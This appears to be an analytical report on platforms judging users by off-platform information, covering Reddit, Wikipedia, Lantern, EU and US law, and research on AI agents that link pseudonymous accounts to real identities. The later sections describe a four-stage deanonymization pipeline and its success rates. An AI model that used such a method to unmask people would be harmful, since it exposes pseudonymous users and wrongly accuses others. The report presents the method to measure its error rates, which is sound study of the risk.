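Reddit lets moderators see the full history, including hidden posts, of anyone who posts in their community. This access lasts 28 days and, according to Social Media Today, can also begin when a person messages the moderators or asks to join a private community. Moderators are volunteers, not Reddit employees, so someone who hides their posts in a support group for alcoholics may reveal them to a stranger by asking a question in a cooking community. Reddit says moderators need the history to assess posts and members. Many moderators read a poster's history before deciding whether to remove something, and some also search the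 wider internet.

Some communities go further and use bots to ban anyone who has posted in certain other communities. They do this mainly to prevent brigading, in which members of one community flood another to disrupt it. Saferbot, an independent tool listed by Just Tech, is a bot against brigading and harassment, according to its own description. A few volunteer moderators cannot read hundreds of hostile comments in an evening, and banning people in advance spares them the work.

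Posting in one community is weak evidence of what someone will do in another. Suppose 10,000 people have posted in a hostile community and 200 of them would join a raid. A bot that bans all 10,000 would stop every raider, but only 2 percent of the people it bans would be raiders. Some of the other 9,800 may have posted there only to argue with the raiders. A community under attack might reasonably accept such a broad ban for a weekend, but a permanent ban needs better evidence.

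Reddit's newest moderation tool, Rules Hub, announced in August 2026, uses large language models to judge whether a post or comment violates the intent of a community's rule. Older automatic filters mostly looked for particular words or patterns. Horne (2026) explains in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* that moderators write the rules, can try them on old posts first, and choose whether the tool sends a suspected violation to a human queue or removes it automatically. They can also read logs of why it acted. More than 700 communities had tested Rules Hub when it was announced. Reddit made it available to newly created communities but said it was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated ones.

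Rules Hub does not appear to read a user's account history. Reddit's announcement and the press reports describe it as comparing posts and comments with rules, and none mentions the user's past activity. This is not conclusive, because Reddit has not published a full list of what the model receives. But it fits Reddit's stated wish, quoted in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026), for communities to "rely less on things like karma and account age". Karma is a score based on other users' votes on a person's contributions, and many communities use it to keep out newcomers who might be spammers.

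Other Reddit tools do assess accounts. TechWyse's *Reddit’s AI Spam Crackdown Turns Forum Seeding Into A Brand Safety Risk* mentions a reputation filter and a detector for people who return after a ban. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) describes Rules Hub as one part of a larger set of tools that will take over automatic enforcement. When Rules Hub sends a comment to the human queue, the moderator can still open the author's history. The final decision may therefore depend partly on what the author wrote elsewhere, even if the AI judged the comment only by its words.

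### Wikipedia and the protection of pseudonyms

Wikipedia's editors mostly work under pseudonyms, and some write about governments or companies that might retaliate. The English Wikipedia therefore treats posting another editor's personal information, such as a legal name or employer, as harassment unless that editor has already disclosed it on Wikipedia. The rule applies even if the information is wrong, and an attempt to expose someone can lead to an immediate block. Editors may not research someone and publish the results just because that person edits under their real name.

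This creates a difficulty when outside information reveals a real violation. Suppose an editor keeps removing criticism from an article about a bank, and another editor finds a professional profile that suggests the first one works in the bank's public relations department. Wikipedia requires paid editors to disclose who pays them, so the profile is relevant. But posting it on a discussion page would make the person's name public, and the profile might belong to someone else.

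Wikipedia handles this by limiting who receives the evidence. The second editor can send it privately to a small group of trusted volunteers or to the Arbitration Committee, a panel that editors elect to settle serious disputes. The committee may consider conduct outside Wikipedia that could harm Wikipedia or its editors. When it hears a case in private, it normally lets the people involved respond before it decides.

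In contextual integrity terms, the rule changes the recipient and the transmission principle but doesn't forbid the flow. An enforcement AI on Wikipedia would need similar limits on what it writes. If it explained a block on a public page by linking to the editor's professional profile, the explanation would break the rule against exposing people.

### Warnings shared between companies

A person banned from one service for grooming children can open an account on another, where staff don't know about the ban. In November 2023, the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual exploitation, announced Lantern, a programme designed to address this problem. Lantern's first members included Discord, Google, Meta, Roblox, Snap and Twitch.

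When a member finds an account that has broken its rules on child exploitation, it can share "signals" with the other members, such as an email address, a username, a keyword that offenders use or a digital fingerprint of an abusive image. The others check whether a signal matches anything on their own services. The Tech Coalition does not treat a signal as proof, and each company is supposed to review the matching account under its own policies before it acts. In an early trial, the file-hosting company Mega shared web addresses that helped Meta find and remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, Facebook pages and Instagram accounts.

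Lantern avoids some of the problems of a web search. It is limited to one kind of very serious harm, the information comes from a company that has seen the conduct on its own service, and a matching email address is usually much better evidence that two accounts share an owner than a similar name is. It also helps children before the company receiving the information has seen any abuse.

The main danger of companies sharing signals about users is that an error can spread. If one company wrongly flags a father who photographed his child's rash for a doctor, other companies may start to investigate him too. A reviewer who then learns that three companies have closed his accounts may take this as strong confirmation, even though all three relied on the same mistake. An enforcement AI can make the same error unless it can see where each company got its information. Users also have little chance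 to correct a signal they don't know about.

### How AI companies use outside signals

Companies that run chatbots also use information from outside their services to find users who break their rules. In August 2024, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that had written articles and comments for an Iranian influence operation. OpenAI said that a Microsoft report on the operation had helped its investigation. The report helped OpenAI find the accounts, and their use of ChatGPT provided evidence of the violation.

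This use is relatively easy to defend. OpenAI already held the conversations it examined, and if the report pointed to the wrong account, the contents of that account could clear its owner. It would be harder to defend banning someone because of a news story when their own conversations were harmless.

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using its services if entities based in countries it does not support, such as China, own more than half of them, directly or indirectly. The rule relies on a fact from outside Claude, and it applies regardless of what a company's employees ask the model to do. Anthropic does at least tell customers in advance which fact counts. Corporate ownership is also usually less private than a person's past, and customers can check it and dispute it with documents.

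### Marinett's three problems

Companies can see the posts they moderate on their own service. Marinett identifies three problems they face when judging abuse that happened elsewhere.

The first is competence. A platform has no special access to the facts of an alleged assault, and its staff have little experience getting and weighing evidence from third parties. They may punish innocent people or let guilty ones go. Twitch acknowledged in 2021 that these investigations were "vastly more complex" than ordinary ones and depended on the police and other services to share evidence. It uses a law firm for this reason. An enforcement AI can read far more documents than a lawyer can, and it may find the original of a doubtful screenshot. But much of the evidence about an assault is not online, and a system that only searches the web may treat an accusation as well supported because many people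 repeat it.

His second problem is that the information is highly sensitive for both the complainant and the accused. Someone who reports a sexual assault needs to know who will read the report, how the platform will decide, and whether the accused will learn who complained. Twitch says that only a very limited group sees such reports. A company that gave these reports to an enforcement AI would have to keep their details out of notices to the accused and out of the system's later decisions about other people.

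The third problem is that a ban can severely affect the accused, especially someone who earns a living on the platform. Marinett argues that a ban therefore calls for stronger procedural protection than a deleted post does. Yet he found less information about off-platform cases than about ordinary ones. Twitch reported more than 1.1 million enforcement actions against accounts in the second half of 2020, but did not specify in that report how many concerned conduct elsewhere. Without that number, or a count of successful appeals, outsiders cannot estimate how often Twitch accuses the wrong person.

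Marinett thinks such policies may make communities healthier, and he does not conclude that platforms should abandon them. But he thinks a platform that adopts one must also commit to fairness and accountability. His argument concerns abuse with identifiable victims, such as assault and harassment. He sets aside hate speech and membership of terrorist groups, though he allows that some of the same concerns may apply.

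### Rules written for people

The table compares the published rules of the five services. "Right of reply" includes any chance to answer before the decision or appeal it afterwards.

| Service | Conduct covered | Proof required | Age limit | Right of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch | Listed grave offences anywhere, and other conduct related to an incident on Twitch | Verifiable evidence; "preponderance" in the 2021 policy | No action on content from before 5 March 2018; leniency for some older offences | Notice during an investigation only in some cases; appeal, except for the gravest offences |
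| Discord | Physical harm to others, or a risk of it | High confidence in both the act and the link to the account | None, but conduct over five years old may be excused | Appeal mentioned in the 2022 statement |
| Roblox | Extremist or criminal ties, bullying and other harm, exposing personal information, certain crimes | None stated in the rule | None stated in the rule | Appeals process for moderation decisions |
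| Wikipedia | Outside conduct that could harm Wikipedia or its editors | No fixed standard; the committee weighs evidence, privately if needed | None | Normally a chance to respond before the committee decides |
| Reddit | An account's activity in other communities, at the moderators' discretion | None set for moderators who use the history | 28 days of access, but to posts of any age | Users can write to the moderators |

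Twitch, Discord and Wikipedia wrote their rules for human investigators. Twitch relies on lawyers and a team that works with the police, Discord's 2022 statement refers to its Trust & Safety staff, and Wikipedia depends on elected volunteers. Reddit's 28 days of access are likewise for a "mod team", although bots can also read public histories. Roblox's rule does not specify who investigates. Roblox's *2025 H2 California Terms of Service Transparency Report* describes AI models that make most routine decisions about content and human moderators who handle cases that need more judgement. It says that a user's earlier violations on Roblox can increase the penalty, but it does not explain how the company weighs conduct elsewhere.

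Rules written for human investigators leave some limits unstated because investigators have little time. Twitch promises that it "will not actively monitor other websites", and its staff could hardly have done so for millions of users. The promise clearly forbids using an AI to watch other sites all day for misconduct by Twitch users. It is less clear whether it forbids using an AI to run one search each time somebody reports a comment. No single search amounts to monitoring, but after a few million reports the company would have looked up a large share of its active users. A company that uses an AI for this work would need to state what may trigger a search, as well as what may justify a ban.

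## What the law forbids and permits

The law limits how far a platform can enforce rules about its users' conduct elsewhere. European Union law restricts how companies collect and combine personal data, including data that anyone can read. In the United States, a private platform may generally exclude anyone for almost any reason. Many services operate in both places, so they may be allowed to search for outside information about a user in Ohio but not about a user in Spain.

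### The EU's ban on social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits social scoring, in which an AI rates people and the rating leads to unfair treatment. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers companies as well as governments. Breaking it can cost a company €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, and a user's consent is no defence.

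*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, breaks the ban into conditions, all of which a system must meet to be illegal. Someone must sell, supply or use an AI system, which is true of any enforcement AI. The system must evaluate or classify people, whether with a number or a label such as "high risk". It must do so using their social behaviour or their personal characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted. The Commission interprets social behaviour broadly, to include paying debts, volunteering and using online services.

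The evaluation must also extend over "a certain period of time". The Commission takes this to exclude a single rating that uses data from one very specific context, but it warns against using the condition to get around the ban. An enforcement AI that keeps a trust score for every member and updates it each month clearly meets the condition. It is less clear whether an AI that investigates a member once, after a report, meets it, because that single judgement may draw on ten years of posts.

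Finally, the score must lead to detrimental or unfavourable treatment. That treatment must either take place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. Unfavourable treatment doesn't have to cause harm. One of the Commission's examples is singling people out for extra fraud inspections, so the ban can still apply if a company uses outside information only to open investigations. Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily avoid the ban, because the score need not be the only cause of the treatment, as long as it plays a sufficiently important role. The ban can also apply when another company produced the score.

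The Commission decides whether two contexts are unrelated by looking for an apparent connection between the data and the purpose of the evaluation. It finds none when a welfare agency estimates the risk of fraud from people's behaviour on social platforms, or when a life insurer sets premiums using irrelevant spending data from a bank. It says such uses usually go against people's reasonable expectations. This approach resembles contextual integrity, but Nissenbaum starts with the norms of the setting the information came from, while the Commission is mainly concerned with whether the information is relevant in the setting where it is used.

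The Commission allows platforms to profile users for safety on their own services if the data is relevant and the consequences are not disproportionate to the user's misbehaviour. It also allows companies to check customers for fraud using their transactions, history and other objectively relevant sources. Ratings that passengers give drivers fall outside the ban too, unless an AI combines them with other information to evaluate the driver. But if a regulator investigates, the company has to show that it obtained the data lawfully and used only data related to the context.

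The European Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final word. In *EU AI Act unpacked 24*, the law firm Freshfields called the Commission's reading of the prohibited practices notably broad, so a court might narrow it.

If the AI in the forum case labels the member a probable racist because of the abuse on the other site, it has classified a person by their social behaviour. The forum can argue that the contexts are related, since both are online discussions and the abuse may explain what the comment meant. The member can reply that people don't expect a forum to read what they write elsewhere.

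Even if the contexts are related, a ban from the forum must be proportionate to the person's "social behaviour", and it is unclear whether that includes the abuse on the other site. If only behaviour on the forum counts, there was no misbehaviour to justify a ban. A single search after a report probably falls outside the prohibition, but a reputation score that followed each member from case to case would be much riskier.

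The operator of the children's game has a stronger position. A grooming conviction is obviously relevant to children's safety, and both closer monitoring and a ban from the game seem proportionate to such a serious offence. The operator would face more legal risk if its AI instead predicted from personality traits alone that a player would groom children. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits AI systems that predict crimes solely by profiling people or assessing their personality, because people should be judged on what they have actually done.

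### Purpose limitation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a more common obstacle for enforcement AIs than the social scoring ban, because it covers almost any use of personal data by services that operate in the EU, not just scoring. A public post is still personal data, so a forum needs a legal basis to search for it. The most likely basis is the forum's "legitimate interests", which suffice only if the search is necessary to serve those interests and the user's own interests do not outweigh them. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, but the owner of a public forum usually cannot rely on that exemption, however small the forum is.

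Article 5(1)(b) requires companies to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process it later in a way that is incompatible with them. Lawyers call this rule purpose limitation. Article 6(4) explains how to test compatibility when a company wants to use data for a new purpose and has neither consent nor a specific law to rely on. The company must consider:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
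- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- how sensitive the data is
- what could happen to the person as a result
- safeguards such as encryption

Suppose a game company collects payment details to sell virtual clothes. Using those details to catch someone paying with a stolen card is closely linked to that purpose, and players would expect it. The link is weak if the company uses them to work out which players are in debt and then treats those players as likely scammers. A player could then lose an account for being in debt.

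The test is harder to apply when the data comes from another organisation. On one reading, a forum that copies posts from another site is collecting them afresh for its own purpose, so it needs a legal basis but doesn't have to show that its purpose is compatible with the other site's. On a stricter reading, the original purpose still limits what later recipients may do, since companies could otherwise escape the rule by copying from each other. The choice may matter less than it seems, because a court also considers the user's reasonable expectations when it weighs the forum's interests against the user's. Here, the forum would struggle to show that the search was necessary, because it could judge the comment by its words and had no violation to investigate.

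Article 10 also applies to the children's game. It allows a company to process data about criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards. A 2011 EU directive required member states to let employers ask about convictions for child sexual abuse when recruiting people to work with children, but this provision does not cover players. Unless national law gives the game company a similar right, its AI may not be allowed to process the court record.

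The children's game therefore passes the social scoring test more easily than the forum but faces the stricter rule in data protection law. Lawmakers could resolve this by authorising a limited check on adults who want to chat with children.

### Sensitive facts that an AI infers

Under Article 9 of the GDPR, companies may not process data that reveals facts such as a person's health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, religion or political opinions unless an exception applies. An AI can infer many of these facts from ordinary writing, so it matters whether Article 9 also covers inferences.

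In Case C-184/20, the Court of Justice decided in 2022 that data not sensitive in itself can count as sensitive if it allows sensitive information to be deduced. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, including the name of their spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The Court held that publishing the partner's name counted as processing sensitive data because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, C-21/23, it held that orders for medicines were health data even though it was only probable that the customer was also the patient.

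If an enforcement AI infers from a member's posts that they have a drinking problem, it is probably processing health data, even if the member never mentioned alcohol and the inference is only a guess. Similarly, a system that infers someone's political opinions from their posts about immigration is probably processing data about political opinions.

Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. Almost any fact can support some deduction about health or religion, so even a surname or a restaurant order would be sensitive if every possible deduction counted. Britain's data protection regulator, which applies a similar law, considers how certain the inference is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately, so a moderator who happens to read a post about a hospital visit would be treated differently from an AI that builds a health profile. The Lithuanian judgment is hard to reconcile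 with a test of deliberate inference, because the ethics commission was not trying to find out anyone's sexual orientation.

One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The racist forum posts are open to everyone, but the exception applies only if this member wrote them, which is only probable by the AI's estimate. It is also debatable whether someone who publishes an opinion under a pseudonym has made it public as their own. The Court read the exception narrowly in 2024, in Case C-446/21. The privacy activist Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, and the Court held that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation from outside Facebook for advertising.

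### Combining data from several services

In 2019 Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining users' Facebook data with data from its other services and from third-party websites unless the users consented. Facebook's owner challenged the order, and in 2023 the Court of Justice interpreted the relevant EU law in Case C-252/21. Most of the judgment concerns personalised advertising, but parts of it apply to enforcement.

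Meta argued that it needed the outside data partly to keep its network secure. The Court accepted that security can be a legitimate interest, but told the German court to check whether data from outside Facebook was necessary for it. Meta could not, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in detecting crime for the police, because that was unrelated to its business. A game company should therefore justify a search by the safety of its own players, not by a general wish to catch offenders.

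The Court also held that when a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate out the sensitive items, the prohibition in Article 9 applies to the whole set if it contains even one such item. An enforcement AI that reads someone's entire posting history will almost certainly come across something about health, religion or politics, so a search for one specific fact is easier to defend.

The Digital Markets Act places a further limit on the largest companies, which it calls "gatekeepers", such as Meta, Alphabet and Amazon. Article 5(2) bars a gatekeeper from combining personal data from one of its main services with data from its other services or from third parties, unless the user is given a specific choice and consents. A gatekeeper may also combine data without consent to meet a legal duty, protect vital interests such as a person's life, or carry out a public task, but it cannot rely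 on its own legitimate interests.

For example, Twitch, which Amazon owns, would generally need a streamer's consent to judge them by what they had bought or reviewed on Amazon's marketplace, and few people suspected of misconduct would give it. It is less clear whether a web search that an AI runs on one user after a complaint counts as combining data from "third-party services", since the drafters were mainly concerned with the advantage companies gain by pooling data on a large scale.

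### People who work through platforms

For drivers and couriers, an EU rule comes close to banning the use of outside information directly. Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), bars digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to collect any personal data about a person "while that person is not offering or performing platform work". Platforms also may not use these systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to infer facts such as political opinions, health or trade union membership.

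If a courier complains about the company on social media on a day off, Article 7 bars an automated system from collecting the post that day. The rule is less clear if the system waits until the courier's next shift, because the wording refers to when the company collects the data, not when the worker wrote the post. A court would probably reject this loophole because it would defeat the rule's purpose. Read literally, though, Article 7 would also stop an automated system from recording a passenger's complaint after the driver had logged off, even though the complaint concerns the driver's work. Asking whether the information is about the work would handle both cases better than asking when it was collected.

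Most EU countries have not yet put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to an EUobserver count reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had introduced parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published even a draft, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli 2026). The Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, The Brussels Times 2026).

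The delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. A courier in Germany cannot yet sue a delivery app for breaching Article 7, although German courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can. The GDPR already gives these workers some protection. The Dutch regulator used the GDPR to fine Uber almost €825 million for making unlawful automated decisions and telling drivers too little about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

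The directive also covers only people whose work a platform organises at a customer's request. A streamer who earns a living on Twitch would probably fall outside it, even though they could lose as much from a ban as a driver would.

### What the digital omnibus has changed

The EU is revising several of these laws through a package called the digital omnibus. The part on AI has already added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, effective December 2026. This brings the total from eight to ten, so the social scoring ban apparently remains.

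The changes to the GDPR are still proposals. Member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They still have to agree on a text with the European Parliament, where the opposing camps were far apart in early October (Stroebele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). For now, purpose limitation and the rules on sensitive data remain in force unchanged.

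### The freedom to exclude in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Some states have their own, but California's, one of the strictest, exempts much of the information that people have made public. The forum AI's search for public posts would probably fall under that exemption.

American constitutional law mainly limits the government. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred registered sex offenders from social networks that children could join. A private company may still exclude such users, and Facebook's terms bar convicted sex offenders. Under American law, the children's game could adopt the same rule.

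The Constitution may even protect a platform's moderation choices. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to restrict how large platforms moderate content, and the Supreme Court considered both in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It sent the cases back to the lower courts without finally deciding whether the laws were valid. But the majority said that the First Amendment protects a company's selection and arrangement of other people's posts in a feed as expression. Justice Samuel Alito and two colleagues regarded these remarks as non-binding.

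Lawyers disagree about how far *Moody* reaches. Removing a racist post from a feed expresses a view about what belongs there, but banning someone for an assault at a convention could be either an expression of whom the community welcomes or simply a business decision about safety. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also asked, in a separate opinion, whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI to remove "hateful" content and leaves the AI to decide what is hateful. A company that sets detailed rules for its enforcement AI would have a better claim to protection than one that lets the AI decide both what to look up and what matters.

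Platforms can also defend themselves under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Courts have often relied on this to dismiss lawsuits by banned users. Another part of Section 230 protects services that act in good faith to restrict material they consider objectionable. That protection applies more clearly to deleting a post than to banning someone for offline conduct such as assault, which is not "material".

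Section 230 may not protect a company that breaks its own promises. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court allowed users to pursue claims that Meta had broken a contractual promise to act against fraudulent advertisements. A user might similarly argue that Twitch is bound by its promise not to monitor other websites. But most terms of service give the company so much discretion that such a claim would be difficult to win.

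Some American laws restrict the use of particular kinds of outside information. California lets people use its public register of sex offenders only to protect someone at risk, and otherwise forbids using it to deny a person a business's services. A children's game could plausibly rely on the exception for protecting people at risk, but a used-furniture marketplace would find that harder.

The broadest of these laws is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (1970), which governs companies that compile reports about people's credit, character or reputation for others to use in decisions about loans, insurance, jobs and certain other transactions. These companies may provide reports only for permitted purposes and must follow reasonable procedures to make them as accurate as possible. They must leave out most negative information after seven years, but can report convictions indefinitely. In 2012 the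 data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle government charges that it had sold profiles, which included information from social networks, to employers without following the Act.

The Act would rarely apply to the two invented cases, because a forum account is not a loan or a job, and a platform that searches the web for its own use is not supplying reports to anyone else. The Act is more likely to apply if a delivery app buys a background report on a courier, although courts have disagreed about whether its employment rules protect independent contractors.

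A company that sells AI-written profiles of users to many platforms would be closer to the businesses Congress had in mind. In December 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating many more data brokers as reporting companies under the Act, but withdrew the proposal in May 2025. The Act's coverage of such a company therefore still depends largely on how the company expects its customers to use the profiles.

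## Checking that the outside account belongs to the user

An enforcement AI learns nothing about a user from a post on another site if someone else wrote it. In the forum case, the AI has concluded that a member "probably" owns an account that posts racial abuse. If the AI is wrong, the forum will judge the member by the words of someone the member may never have heard of.

Most research on account linking treats it as an attack on privacy. A platform that looked for its users' other accounts would rely on the same methods, so the results also suggest roughly how often it would accuse the wrong person.

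### From film ratings to language models

Researchers could link anonymous records to people long before language models existed. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that a zip code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87 percent of Americans. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov described an attack on the Netflix Prize dataset, a set of film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They matched some of the ratings to public reviews on IMDb. Attacks like this needed either structured data or hours of work by a skilled investigator.

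Language models can work from ordinary posts, and the best of them also do better than the 2008 method when there is little evidence. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a few of a person's Netflix ratings, with the stars and dates slightly altered, and asked them to find that person among 1,000 anonymous users. With eight ratings, the agents and the 2008 method all succeeded at least 97 percent of the time. With only two, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.0 to 60.2 percent for the 2008 method. An agent running Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3 percent of the time and often failed because it could not decide between several plausible candidates.

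Lermen and colleagues gave their agent a harder task, with no list of candidates. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. The agent then searched the web for each person. It named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, so 90 percent of the names it gave were right. It abstained on another 86, which leaves one user unaccounted for.

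The agent found fewer people on Reddit. It correctly named 13 of 25 academics and got 5 wrong. Of 36 people who had asked for advice on their software careers, it named 9 correctly and 1 incorrectly. The researchers suggest that many of those asking for career advice discussed software in general terms, without mentioning employers or projects that would set them apart.

### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

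To test linking on thousands of accounts, Lermen and colleagues built a method with four stages.

- **Extract.** A language model reads a user's posts, ignores generic remarks and lists details that could identify the person, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby.
- **Search.** The system converts each profile into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that profiles with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then picks the 15 to 100 candidates closest to the user.
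- **Reason.** A language model compares the user's profile with those on the shortlist and chooses the likeliest match. In some experiments, a stronger model then checks that choice.
- **Calibrate.** The system scores its confidence in each proposed match and drops those below a threshold. In one experiment the scores came from a tournament, in which a model repeatedly saw two proposed matches and judged which was more plausible.

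They tried this method in three experiments. In the first, they matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. In the second, they took people who had posted in Reddit's main film community and tried to find their posts in smaller film communities, using only the opinions they gave of films. In the third, they split each Reddit user's history into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and tried to match the two parts.

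| Experiment | Candidate accounts | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Netflix-style baseline at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit, earlier to later posts | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The baseline adapts the 2008 attack. For the LinkedIn experiment, it reduces each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. This checklist misses most of what people reveal in conversation. The baseline gives each attribute a weight of 1/log(1 + c), where c is the number of users who have it, so an attribute that 10 people have counts almost four times as much as one that 10,000 have. To compare two people, it adds up the weights of the attributes they share and divides by the total weight of all attributes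 that either has. The baseline ranked the right account first for only 5.1 percent of people.

Recall in the film experiment was low partly because many users had written little. At 90 percent precision, the method found 3.1 percent of users who had discussed one film in both places, but 48.1 percent of those who had discussed ten or more. An enforcement AI that linked accounts this way would mostly catch people who post a lot. Someone who keeps a separate account for abuse and never mentions their own life there would be harder to find.

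Matching gets only moderately harder as the pool of candidates grows. In the LinkedIn experiment, recall at 90 percent precision fell from 68.3 percent with 1,000 candidates to 55.2 percent with 89,000. For a pool of one million, the researchers roughly estimate recall of 45 percent with the reasoning stage and 12 percent without it.

Lermen and colleagues warn that their test users were probably easier to identify than most people. People who link their Hacker News account to LinkedIn may not care much about anonymity, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than an official account and a secret one would. They therefore expect lower recall in real use, but argue that the false positive rate should carry over because a well-calibrated method should not make more wrong guesses about an average user. This is less reassuring for enforcement, because in most of the experiments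 every user had a match to find, while many forum members have none. The experiments also didn't include accounts forged to get someone else into trouble.

### Confident answers about the wrong person

Other evidence comes from interviews that Anthropic conducted with 1,250 professionals and published with identifying details removed. For *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work and had an agent search for the publications. The agent found the right work for six of the 24, in about four minutes and for less than $0.50 each. It had given seven matches its highest confidence rating, but Li rejected one after reading the interview and the papers. The scientist's main project was apparently still under review, and the agent had found similar papers by a largely overlapping group of authors.

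Lermen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11, but in two cases the interview contradicted the person's academic profile. They count the other nine as correct, but acknowledge in a summary of the work that they could only check them by hand because nobody has published the true identities.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided this problem by generating 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The best five of the 15 language model configurations they tested named the right person 47 to 48 percent of the time. Three models could identify 15 to 28 percent of the people from memory, without searching the web. Models have improved quickly. On 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, succeeded 42 percent of the time with web search, while GPT-5.6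 Terra, from July 2026, succeeded 95 percent of the time at its highest reasoning setting.

For six configurations, keeping only the answers that the model labelled "high" or "very high" confidence raised precision from 18–45 percent to 89–97 percent. But the labels meant different things in different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97 percent of the time when it rated its confidence "very high", but only 44 percent of the time when it chose "high". A platform that switches to a new model therefore has to measure its error rates again, even if it keeps the same threshold.

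Wen and Li also looked at cases where the right person appeared in the search results but the model did not choose them. In 81.6 percent of these, it named someone else. An enforcement AI that made this mistake would create a file linking an uninvolved person to someone else's conduct.

A system can also narrow down who a user might be without identifying them. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built AutoProfiler, in which four AI agents plan the work, collect a user's posts, extract personal facts and resolve contradictions. The researchers manually entered the facts inferred about the ten Reddit users with the most identifying profiles into LinkedIn's search filters. This left fewer than five candidates for each user. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender left a single candidate. A list of four candidates is useful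 to an investigator, but it includes at least three people who are not the user.

### When most users have no match

A language model can also compare writing directly. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) searches tens of thousands of texts by dividing them into groups and asking a model to choose the most likely match in each. A simple tournament like this always produces a winner, even if the true author is not in it, so a platform needs to know how often its system proposes a match when none exists.

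Lermen and colleagues give a formula that takes this into account:

Precision = πTPR / (πTPR + πFMR + (1 − π)FPIR)

- **π** is the base rate, meaning the share of the people checked who really have a matching account among the candidates.
- **TPR**, the true positive rate, is the share of people with a match for whom the system finds the right account. It is the same as recall.
- **FMR**, the false match rate, is the share of people with a match for whom the system picks the wrong account.
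- **FPIR**, the false positive identification rate, is the share of people without a match for whom the system proposes an account anyway.

The top of the fraction counts the correct links, and the bottom counts all the links that the system proposes.

Suppose a forum checks 10,000 members for accounts on a site known for racial abuse. Among members who have an account there, its system finds the right one for 45 percent (a TPR of 0.45) and picks the wrong one for 0.5 percent. It also wrongly matches 0.5 percent of members who have no account there. The first two rates are close to those in the LinkedIn experiment, where the method found 45 percent of users at 99 percent precision, which implies a wrong match for about 0.5 percent. The third rate is an assumption, because everyone in that experiment had a match.

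| | Half the members have a match | 1% of the members have a match |
|---|---|---|
| Members with a match | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct links | 2,250 | 45 |
| Wrong links for members with a match | 25 | 0.5 |
| Wrong links for members without a match | 25 | 49.5 |
| Precision | about 98% | about 47% |

The system is equally good in both columns. But when only 1 percent of members have an account on the other site, more than half of its links are wrong, and almost all of the wrong links involve members who have no account there.

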